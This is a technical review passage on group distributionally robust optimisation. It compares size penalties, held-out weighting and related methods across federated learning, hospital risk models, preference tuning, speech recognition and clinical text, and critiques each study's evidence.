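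In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise four lung conditions in chest scans, with a group for each combination of condition and sex. One group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only 5 of the 734 training scans. They added a penalty of α times the KL divergence of the group weights from equal weights, and report that α = 0.5 worked best.

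Their formulas do not support that explanation. The divergence appears in the network's training loss but does not depend on the network's parameters, so its gradient with respect to them is zero. The update for the group weights does not include the divergence either, so α, as the formulas are written, cannot change the direction of any training step. The scores for the smallest group look more like chance than a response to α. The group's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.53, 0.33, 0.38, 0.64 and 0.32 at α values of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

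The method also puts the smallest group at a disadvantage because it counts any group absent from a batch as having zero loss, so the absent group's weight shrinks relative to those of the groups present. With random batches of eight scans, a group of 5 would appear in only about one batch in nineteen.

### One bound with two opposite uses

In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model while each keeps its own data. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) trains the model for the worst mixture of clients, because nobody knows which clients will use it most. If each client is a demographic group and every mixture is allowed, this is group DRO.

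Their bound says how far a mixture's expected loss may exceed its training loss. Apart from terms that are the same for every mixture, it grows in proportion to

√( Σ_g q_g² / n_g ).

When one group has all the weight, this is 1/√n_g, which is the form of the size penalty. When the weights equal the groups' shares of the data, it is 1/√n, as in ordinary learning theory. For a mixture of groups, the size penalty is the weighted average of the groups' penalties. The table compares the two quantities on Waterbirds, using a constant of 2 for both.

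| Group weights | Size penalty | Federated bound | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on landbirds on land | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.37 |
| All on waterbirds on land | 0.267 | 0.267 | 84.6 |
| Equal | 0.128 | 0.078 | 6.3 |
| Group shares | 0.047 | 0.029 | 0 |

The bound is lower for mixtures of several groups because chance errors in separate groups partly cancel, but this doesn't change the worst case. The square root is a convex function of q, so its sum with the mixture's training loss reaches its maximum when all the weight is on a single group. That maximum is max_g { L_g(θ) + C/√n_g }, the adjusted objective of Sagawa and colleagues.

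Mohri and colleagues draw a different method from the bound. They choose the model that minimises

max_q { Σ_g q_g · L_g(θ) − μ · χ²(q) } + γ‖θ‖, with χ²(q) = Σ_g (q_g − p_g)² / p_g,

where p_g is group g's share of the data. The quantity χ² rises with the bound, since n · Σ_g q_g²/n_g = χ² + 1. The uncertainty that the size penalty adds to a small group's loss is thus subtracted here, and mixtures that lean on small groups count for less.

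As long as no weight becomes negative, the best weights are

q_g = p_g · (1 + (L_g − L̄) / (2μ)).

Suppose waterbirds on land have a training loss 0.5 above the overall average L̄, and μ is 0.1. Their weight is then 4.1%, compared with their 1.2% share of the training data. Adding a size penalty with C = 2 raises the weight only to 5.4%, whereas lowering μ to 0.01 without a size penalty would raise it to 30%.

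The signs are opposite because Mohri and colleagues exclude mixtures for which the data cannot support a good guarantee, while Sagawa and colleagues keep all mixtures and allow for more error in groups with little data. Which choice is better depends on whether a small group's training loss is too high or too low. If it is too high by chance, or because a few labels are wrong, a limit on the group weights stops the model from putting too much emphasis on that group. But if a network has memorised its data, the small group's training loss is too low, and a limit on the group weights does not correct this.

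Mohri and colleagues also advise against splitting data into too many small clients, and suggest clustering the clients. *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness* (2024) gives a related bound, which loosens as the permitted set of weights grows to include weights further from the groups' usual proportions.

### Setting the weights on held-out data

A loss measured on held-out data already includes the generalisation gap, so there is no need to estimate the gap from n_g. Martinez Gil and colleagues use this in a two-level version of group DRO. They train the network on one part of the data. After each epoch, they measure every group's error on the other part and multiply the group's weight by the exponential of a step size times that error. A group therefore gains weight if the network has memorised its training examples but does poorly on new ones. Ordinary group DRO would not upweight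 such a group, because its training loss is near zero.

Weights alone stop mattering once the network fits its training data, so they combined this with a loss that divides the margin of each correctly classified example by its group's weight. For linear classifiers on separable data, the margins required in the limit are then proportional to the group weights. These margins depend on the held-out errors, rather than on the group sizes as in the work of Kini and colleagues.

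The table gives worst-group error in per cent, averaged over five runs with a weak ℓ2 penalty.

| Data set | ERM | Group DRO | Held-out weights | Held-out weights and margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 33.8 | 33.2 | 16.5 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 21.8 | 21.9 |
| Adult (income) | 44.1 | 24.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 |
| HAM10K (skin lesions) | 16.1 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 |
| German Credit | 100.0 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 63.8 |

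On Waterbirds, the full method reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.9%, close to the 90.5% of group DRO with the size penalty. The comparison is only approximate because Martinez Gil and colleagues redrew the split between training and validation data for each run. On CIFAR-10, Adult and HAM10K, held-out weights improved on group DRO by less than 4 points. The gain on German Credit was 15 points, but the figures for that data set are unreliable because it has only 1,000 people in eight groups and the standard deviation between runs exceeded 20 points for both two-level methods in the table.

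One result also suggests that the training can miss good solutions. When the objective was 90% of the worst-group error plus 10% of the average error, training with held-out weights gave a score of 24.9% on Waterbirds. The models trained to minimise only the worst-group error would have scored at most 16.5% on this measure, because the average error cannot exceed the worst-group error.

The theory shows what held-out data buys. If every round used a fresh held-out set, then with probability at least 1 − α the true worst-group error, averaged over the models from all rounds, would exceed the held-out figure by at most

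√( ln(m/α) / (2 · n_val) ),

where m is the number of groups and n_val the size of the smallest held-out group. The complexity of the network does not appear. Reusing one held-out set adds a term for the number of weight settings the method can choose from, which is still far smaller than the number of possible networks.

But this advantage can disappear when a held-out group is small. With four groups and α = 0.05, the margin of error is 0.13 for the 133 waterbirds on land in the usual validation set. A validation set with the training proportions would contain only about 14 of them, and the margin would be 0.40, the same as the earlier bound for 56 training examples and a million possible models.

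### A bound with two smallest groups

Shen and colleagues learn the limit on the group weights from validation data. The lower level of their optimisation problem fits the final layer to the training data, with an ℓ2 penalty of strength λ and a penalty of strength η on the squared distance between the group weights and equal weights. The upper level adjusts η, the feature-shift radii r_g and the rest of the network to minimise the worst group's validation loss.

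They prove a bound for the case where the rest of the network is fixed. Up to constant factors, the true worst-group loss exceeds that of any chosen reference model by at most

√(ln m / n_tr) + √(ln m / n_val) + min { λ + η + 1/(λ · η · n_tr) } + √(k · ln ρ / n_val).

Here n_tr and n_val are the sizes of the smallest group in the training and validation data. The minimum is over the permitted settings, k is the number of settings learned, and ρ measures how sensitive the fitted model is to them. Having many examples in the other groups does not tighten any of these terms.

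The third term describes a trade-off in which stronger penalties move the model away from the true worst-group objective, while weaker ones make it depend too much on individual examples. Ignoring constants, the best value of both λ and η is n_tr^(−1/3), which is 0.26 when the smallest group has 56 examples and 0.09 when it has 1,387. A smaller group therefore needs a tighter limit on the weights, whereas the size penalty has the opposite effect on them.

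Holding out data from a small group leaves few examples for either training or validation. If a group has 56 examples, the sum 1/√n_tr + 1/√n_val is lowest with 28 on each side, where it is 0.38. Holding out only 14 makes it 0.42. Training on all 56 would reduce the first term to 0.13, but would leave no examples for checking the result. The size penalty also requires held-out data, because C has to be chosen on it. Choosing among six values of one constant requires less of that data than learning a separate radius for every group, which raises k from 2 to 6 with four groups.

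In the experiments, the upper level also trained most of the network on the validation data, so k would be in the millions and the validation loss no longer measures performance on unseen examples. Shen and colleagues tested on data in which the smallest group differs between training and testing. In their version of CelebA, for instance, none of the blond men in the training photographs wear glasses, but all 116 in the test photographs do. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

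| Method | Coloured digits | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 59.2 | 34.8 |
| Hierarchical DRO, tuned C and ε | 72.7 | 72.4 | 40.8 |
| Two-level, no feature shifts | 73.9 | 77.0 | 57.9 |
| Two-level, one radius | 74.0 | 81.8 | 59.5 |
| Two-level, one radius per group | 74.2 | 82.8 | 57.4 |

The two-level methods did better than hierarchical DRO, even though hierarchical DRO's tuning included a size penalty. The two-level methods also had more data to fit, since the other methods used the validation examples only to choose settings. On CivilComments, the gain came with a fall in average accuracy from 88.0% to about 79%. Learning a separate radius for each group made no clear difference, as the changes of +0.2, +1.0 and −2.1 points were within the variation between runs.

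The smallest training group in these three data sets had more than 1,400 examples. Shen and colleagues left out Waterbirds, partly because its smallest group had only 56 examples, too few for informative results. Their experiments therefore do not cover the groups that holding out data would harm most.

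## Results for patients, speakers and survey respondents

In Waterbirds and CelebA, the smallest groups also contradict a spurious correlation. Groups of patients, speakers or survey respondents often differ in other ways, such as how common an outcome is, how predictable it is or how long each recording lasts. In several studies of such groups, the smallest group did not have the worst results.

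### Three hospital databases

*A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* covers five prediction tasks in three hospital databases. Three used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict, on admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, stay for at least seven days or return within 30 days. The other two used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths, for 21,139 patients in one database and 30,680 in another. The researchers grouped patients by race and ethnicity, sex or age, one attribute at a time.

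They compared ERM on all patients with training a separate model for each group, group-balanced sampling, selecting models by their worst-group performance, and five versions of group DRO. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives beat ERM on all patients, whether overall, for the worst group or for any single group. The exceptions were mostly improvements in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual ones. For deaths at Stanford, balanced sampling lowered the calibration error for Black patients from 0.0065 to about 0.0030. Group DRO's only improvement on that task was a similar reduction for patients aged 75 to 90. The researchers conclude that improving predictions for a particular group may require data on more of its patients, or measurements that make the outcome easier to predict.

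They also point out that their networks were large and that they had plenty of data. Group DRO might have had more room to improve results with simpler models, smaller cohorts or a more extreme imbalance. Two features of the design may also have put group DRO at a disadvantage. It had to use the network size, learning rate and dropout that suited ERM, although on the image benchmarks it needed much stronger regularisation than usual. The Stanford models also received each patient's age, sex and race as inputs. A flexible network can use these to make different predictions for each group, which leaves less conflict between groups for group DRO to resolve.

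### A penalty on rarity instead of size

Two of the five versions of group DRO added a term that depends on group size. One added C/p_g, where p_g is the group's share of the data, and the other added C · √p_g, which favours large groups. The researchers tried C = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for both.

C/p_g has been described as similar to the adjustment of Sagawa and colleagues, but it depends on a group's share of the data rather than its number of examples. It is the same for 8,000 patients among 200,000 as for 80 among 2,000, whereas the size penalty C/√n_g is ten times as large for the group of 80.

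The table compares the three terms for the Stanford patients. The last column uses half of each group because each model was trained on that many patients.

| Group | Patients | C/p_g, C = 0.01 | C · √p_g, C = 0.01 | C/√n_g, C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8,189 | 0.259 | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Other | 24,649 | 0.086 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Asian | 30,551 | 0.069 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Hispanic | 37,299 | 0.057 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
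| White | 111,452 | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

The ERM model for deaths had an average loss of 0.090. A size penalty with C = 1 would add 0.011 more to the loss for Black patients than to the loss for White patients, a difference of about an eighth of the average loss. The size penalty is therefore a mild correction for groups with thousands of members.

The term C/p_g is far stronger. Even at the lowest C, it adds 0.240 more for Black patients than for White patients, so Black patients would almost always be the worst group under the adjusted objective, however well the model did on them. Training could last for 15,000 batches. If the two groups' losses were equal, the weight on Black patients relative to White patients would grow 11-fold every 1,000 batches, even at the smallest step size in the study.

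All versions of group DRO performed about equally when the groups were based on race or sex, possibly because early stopping selected a network saved before the group weights had changed much. The patient study did not test the size penalty C/√n_g, and its negative result for C/p_g is weak evidence about how a milder penalty would perform.

### Rare outcomes and incomparable losses

Age caused a different problem. The next table shows the Stanford age groups, with death counts calculated from the death rates. AUC is the probability that the ERM model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The last column is the loss of a model that uses only the group's death rate and so gives every patient in the group the same risk.

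| Age | Patients | Deaths | AUC | Loss from the death rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 24,638 | 170 | 0.73 | 0.041 |
| 30–45 | 47,177 | 289 | 0.89 | 0.037 |
| 45–55 | 28,847 | 516 | 0.82 | 0.090 |
| 55–65 | 37,717 | 947 | 0.82 | 0.117 |
| 65–75 | 38,555 | 1,122 | 0.79 | 0.132 |
| 75–90 | 35,206 | 1,436 | 0.73 | 0.171 |

The youngest and oldest groups have the same AUC, but the oldest would have about four times the loss only because more of its patients die. The researchers found that the ERM model's group losses mostly followed the death rates and had almost no relation to AUC or calibration. Group DRO on the raw loss therefore concentrates on the oldest patients, as if the model already served the youngest well. A size penalty would not correct this, because at C = 1 it differs by less than 0.003 between the smallest and largest age groups.

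One version of group DRO compared groups by how much the model improved on predictions from the death rate alone, subtracting the loss of those baseline predictions from the model's loss in each group. When the groups were based on age, every version made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. This version worsened them the least, and a version that set the group weights by AUC instead of loss worsened them the most. AUC is hard to estimate when there are few deaths. For patients aged 18 to 30, its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 0.80, and the test set, with a quarter of the patients, would include only about 42 deaths in that age group.

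Neither group size nor the number of deaths explains the differences in AUC. The group aged 75 to 90 had the most deaths to learn from but one of the two lowest AUCs, so its outcomes are probably harder to predict from the records. Better information about each patient of that age would help more than data from additional patients.

### Size and difficulty tested separately

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied group DRO to preference training, which adjusts a language model using pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. The paper calls its method GRPO. Group relative policy optimisation, an unrelated algorithm for training language models, has the same abbreviation.

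Their algorithm contains group size, but not as a size penalty. It draws each group in proportion to its number of examples, N_g out of N. When it draws group g, it multiplies the group's weight by

exp(η · (N / N_g) · ℓ),

where ℓ is the loss on the example and η is the step size. It scales the gradient by N/N_g too. A group that makes up 12% of the data comes up 12% of the time, and each of its updates is 8.2 times as large. The two effects cancel, so the logarithm of a group's weight rises at a rate set by its average loss alone. If the loss is zero, the factor has no effect, whereas a size penalty would keep raising the small group's weight.

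The correction makes training noisier because a small group receives rare but large updates. For convex losses, Ramesh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of steps needed for a given accuracy. The bound is proportional to N divided by the size of the smallest group. This ratio is 8.2 in their survey data and would be 86 on Waterbirds.

They also ran artificial tests that varied size and difficulty separately. Two groups shared 300 preference pairs, and a group was harder if the two responses in its pairs were closer in quality. There were three cases:

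- **Different sizes, equal difficulty.** With 20% of the pairs in one group and 80% in the other, reweighting by inverse group size did almost as well as group DRO. In one variant the two matched exactly.
- **Equal sizes, different difficulty.** Reweighting was identical to ordinary training, while group DRO achieved a lower worst-group loss.
- **Different sizes and difficulty.** Group DRO had a clear lead over reweighting, which corrects only for size.

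A size penalty would also have no effect in the second case, and in the third it would help only if the smaller group were the harder one. Group DRO did not always improve on ordinary training. In one variant with unequal difficulty, a version of group DRO reduced the worst-group loss but chose worse responses than ordinary training did, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

### Survey respondents in five countries

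The same researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on multiple-choice opinion surveys from Nigeria (572 examples), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country. The preferred response was that country's most popular answer, and the rejected response was another answer chosen at random.

Group DRO improved the worst group's loss and accuracy and narrowed the gap between groups. It raised the weights of groups 2 and 5, which had the worst results, and lowered those of the other three. The paper does not match the group numbers to countries. If the numbers follow the order of its country list, group 2 is Egypt and group 5 is Japan, the country with the most examples.

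On that reading, group size did not predict which groups needed help. A size penalty would have given China the highest priority and Japan the lowest, although China was one of the better-served groups. Nigeria had the lowest loss and Egypt one of the highest, although their sizes differed by only two examples. Ramesh and colleagues trace the disparity to the original language model, which was already less accurate on groups 2 and 5 before preference training began, a difference that the number of fine-tuning examples does not measure.

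The survey experiment also shows why a value of C cannot simply move from one loss to another. Its loss for each pair is

(h − 1/(2β))²,

where h measures how much more strongly the model favours the preferred response than it did at the start. With their β of 0.01, every pair starts with a loss of 50², or 2,500. If 80% of the examples are for training, a size penalty with C = 2 is 0.127 for China and 0.084 for Japan, which is negligible on this scale. C would have to be about 11,500 for the two penalties to differ by a tenth of the starting loss. The range from 0 to 5 that Sagawa and colleagues searched suits the usual classification loss only.

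These results come from five runs on small test sets. A tenth of the Chinese data is about 31 examples, so one answer changes the accuracy by more than three percentage points.

### Languages with equal amounts of speech

Losses are even harder to compare in speech recognition. The usual loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of aligning the whole transcript with the audio, then takes the negative logarithm of the total. Longer recordings and transcripts tend to have higher losses even when the model recognises them equally well. Leaving alignment aside, a model that gives each correct character a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 2.1 on a 20-character transcript and 10.5 on a 100-character one.

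In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because many of its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the languages the models recognised best. They fine-tuned two pretrained speech models, MMS and XLS-R, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training speech per language. The table shows MMS's character error rate on the worst language, in per cent. This rate can exceed 100% because the model can insert extra characters.

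| Set | Worst language under ERM | ERM | Group DRO | CTC-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Min Nan | 60.8 | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| 2 | Cantonese | 49.4 | 55.5 | 44.4 |
| 3 | Korean | 34.2 | 34.0 | 31.3 |
| 4 | Sindhi | 24.0 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| 5 | Japanese | 90.0 | 62.2 | 57.5 |

Across both models and four further runs with more data, group DRO raised the error rate on the worst language in 7 of 14 settings and the average error rate in all 14. It put nearly all the weight on one language for long periods of training.

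Every language in the table had an hour of speech, but the error rates under ERM differed widely. In set 5, the error rate was 90.0% for Japanese and averaged 26.0% over the six languages. A size penalty based on hours would be the same for every language. One based on the number of recordings could do harm, because an hour contains 720 recordings of 5 seconds but only 240 of 15 seconds. The penalty would favour languages with longer recordings, like Spanish, whose weight is already too high.

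For sets 1 and 2, Bartelds and colleagues repeated the training with all the available speech, so the amount differed between languages and reached nine hours for some. The worst language under ERM stayed the same in all four comparisons, and its error rate rose every time. For Cantonese, it rose from 49.4% to 66.9% with MMS and from 68.8% to 97.2% with XLS-R. Cantonese had at least as much speech as before, so its error rate probably rose because other languages now made up more of the training data. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a group's relative size can affect its results, though each figure comes from a single run.

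CTC-DRO makes two changes to group DRO. First, every batch contains about 50 seconds of speech from one language, and the algorithm adds up the losses in the batch instead of averaging them, so that each language's loss covers a similar amount of audio. Second, it multiplies a group's weight by

exp(η · L_g / (q_g + a)),

where a is a smoothing constant. The larger a group's weight already is, the less it grows. At the balance point, q_g + a is proportional to L_g. Suppose one of six languages always has twice the loss of the others. Ordinary group DRO would eventually give it all the weight. With a = 0.1, its weight settles at 36%, and each of the others keeps 13%.

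CTC-DRO had the lowest worst-language error in all 14 settings and the lowest average error in 13. On set 5 with MMS, removing the duration-matched batches raised the worst-language error from 57.5% to 84.6%, and removing the smoothing raised it to 102.1%. The smoothing therefore mattered more, perhaps because matching duration does not remove differences in how predictable languages are. Oren and colleagues had corrected for such differences in text, but Bartelds and colleagues know of no reliable way to estimate them for speech.

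### Messages between patients and clinicians

*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned language models to label what patients and clinicians do in their messages to each other, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The groups are nine kinds of communication, with between 26 and 930 labelled passages each. A size penalty has most effect at these group sizes. At C = 2, it ranges from 0.07 for the largest group to 0.39 for the smallest.

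Standard group DRO, which has no size penalty, did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three smallest of four Llama models ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On those three, the F1 score for the nine labels was 1.9 points lower on average. The researchers attribute this partly to noisy updates. They trained on batches of three examples, so most groups were missing from any one batch.

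STaR-DRO keeps a running average of each group's loss, which stays the same when a batch has no examples from that group. It can reduce the weight of easy groups to exactly zero, but it then converts the weights into multipliers that are never below 1. With the paper's settings and a ceiling of 10, a group that has half of the total weight among nine groups gets a multiplier of about 5.8.

The algorithm divides the batch's loss by the sum of the multipliers, so a larger multiplier for a hard group reduces the influence of easy groups in the same batch. The multipliers therefore only partly do what Fodeh and colleagues describe, which is to emphasise hard groups without suppressing easy ones. In a batch of three examples with multipliers of 5.8, 1 and 1, each easy example has 13% of the influence instead of 33%.

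The new method improved F1 on all four models. The average gain over ordinary fine-tuning was 1.1 points, much smaller than the 21% reduction in the groups' validation losses. F1 here pools all the labels, so it mostly reflects common groups and does not show how much the rarest groups gained.

The groups that often benefited most included a large one, partnership-building by patients, which was the second most common of the nine, with 839 passages. At C = 2, its size penalty would be 0.069, almost the lowest of any group. The labels themselves are part of the difficulty. Partnership-building has one label for patients and another for clinicians, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model often confused the two before fine-tuning. Trained annotators also disagreed at times, with chance-corrected agreement averaging 0.74, where 1 is perfect. More examples would reduce overfitting, but they would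 not remove this ambiguity.

### Choosing which groups to protect

All of these methods require someone to choose the groups, and the obvious choice can be wrong. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray classifier that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Later work found that the classifier relied on chest drains and ECG wires, which were not equally common in men's and women's images. When the test data were balanced for these objects, the classifier was equally accurate for both sexes.

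The researchers recreated this situation in four data sets of digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the label is whether there is fluid around the lungs, the misleading attribute is whether there is a pacemaker, and the second attribute is sex. The misleading attribute matched the label in 95% of the training examples for one sex and 80% for the other, but was unrelated to it in the test data. The researchers trained models with different groupings and measured their accuracy for each value of the second attribute.

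The table gives their averages for group DRO and group-balanced sampling, in per cent and percentage points. The standard deviation of the lower accuracy is about 2 points.

| Groups used in training | Lower of the two accuracies | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5 | 6.4 |
| Second attribute | 69.4 | 7.2 |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9 | 7.4 |
| Misleading attribute and label | 77.9 | 3.2 |
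| Both attributes and label | 79.2 | 2.0 |
| Random groups | 69.3 | 7.5 |

Grouping by the attribute that showed the disparity was no better than grouping at random. Across all the methods in the study, grouping by that attribute lowered overall test performance in 10 of 16 experiments. The groupings that worked combined the misleading attribute with the label, even when the aim was to reduce the gap between the sexes.

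Alloula and colleagues explain this by how closely weighting the groups can make the training data match the test data. They measure the remaining mismatch with the KL divergence, which is 0.527 before weighting. Weighting by sex leaves it unchanged, because most examples from each sex fit the spurious correlation. Weighting by the misleading attribute and the label reduces it to 0.113, and adding sex reduces it to zero. The remaining mismatch predicted test performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97 in absolute value.

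The study did not test a size penalty, but its effect would depend on the choice of groups. Each sex makes up half of the training data, so penalties for groups based on sex alone would be equal and have no effect. With all eight combinations of label and attributes, the smallest groups contain 1.25% of the data each and the largest 23.75%. For 7,000 training images, one of the sizes in the study, the penalties at C = 2 would be 0.21 for the smallest groups and 0.05 for the largest. The smallest groups contain the images that go against the spurious correlation where it is strongest. Because this grouping captures the cause of the errors, the largest penalties would go to the right groups.

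This experiment covers spurious correlations but not groups that are merely under-represented. If researchers merge such groups, they can miss a model's poor performance on one of them. In the patient study, the "other" category combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients with people who declined to state their race. With C = 1, this category has a size penalty of 0.009, whereas a group with 200 training examples would have a penalty of 0.071 on its own. If a model did badly on those 200 patients, neither the category's average loss nor its size penalty would reveal it.
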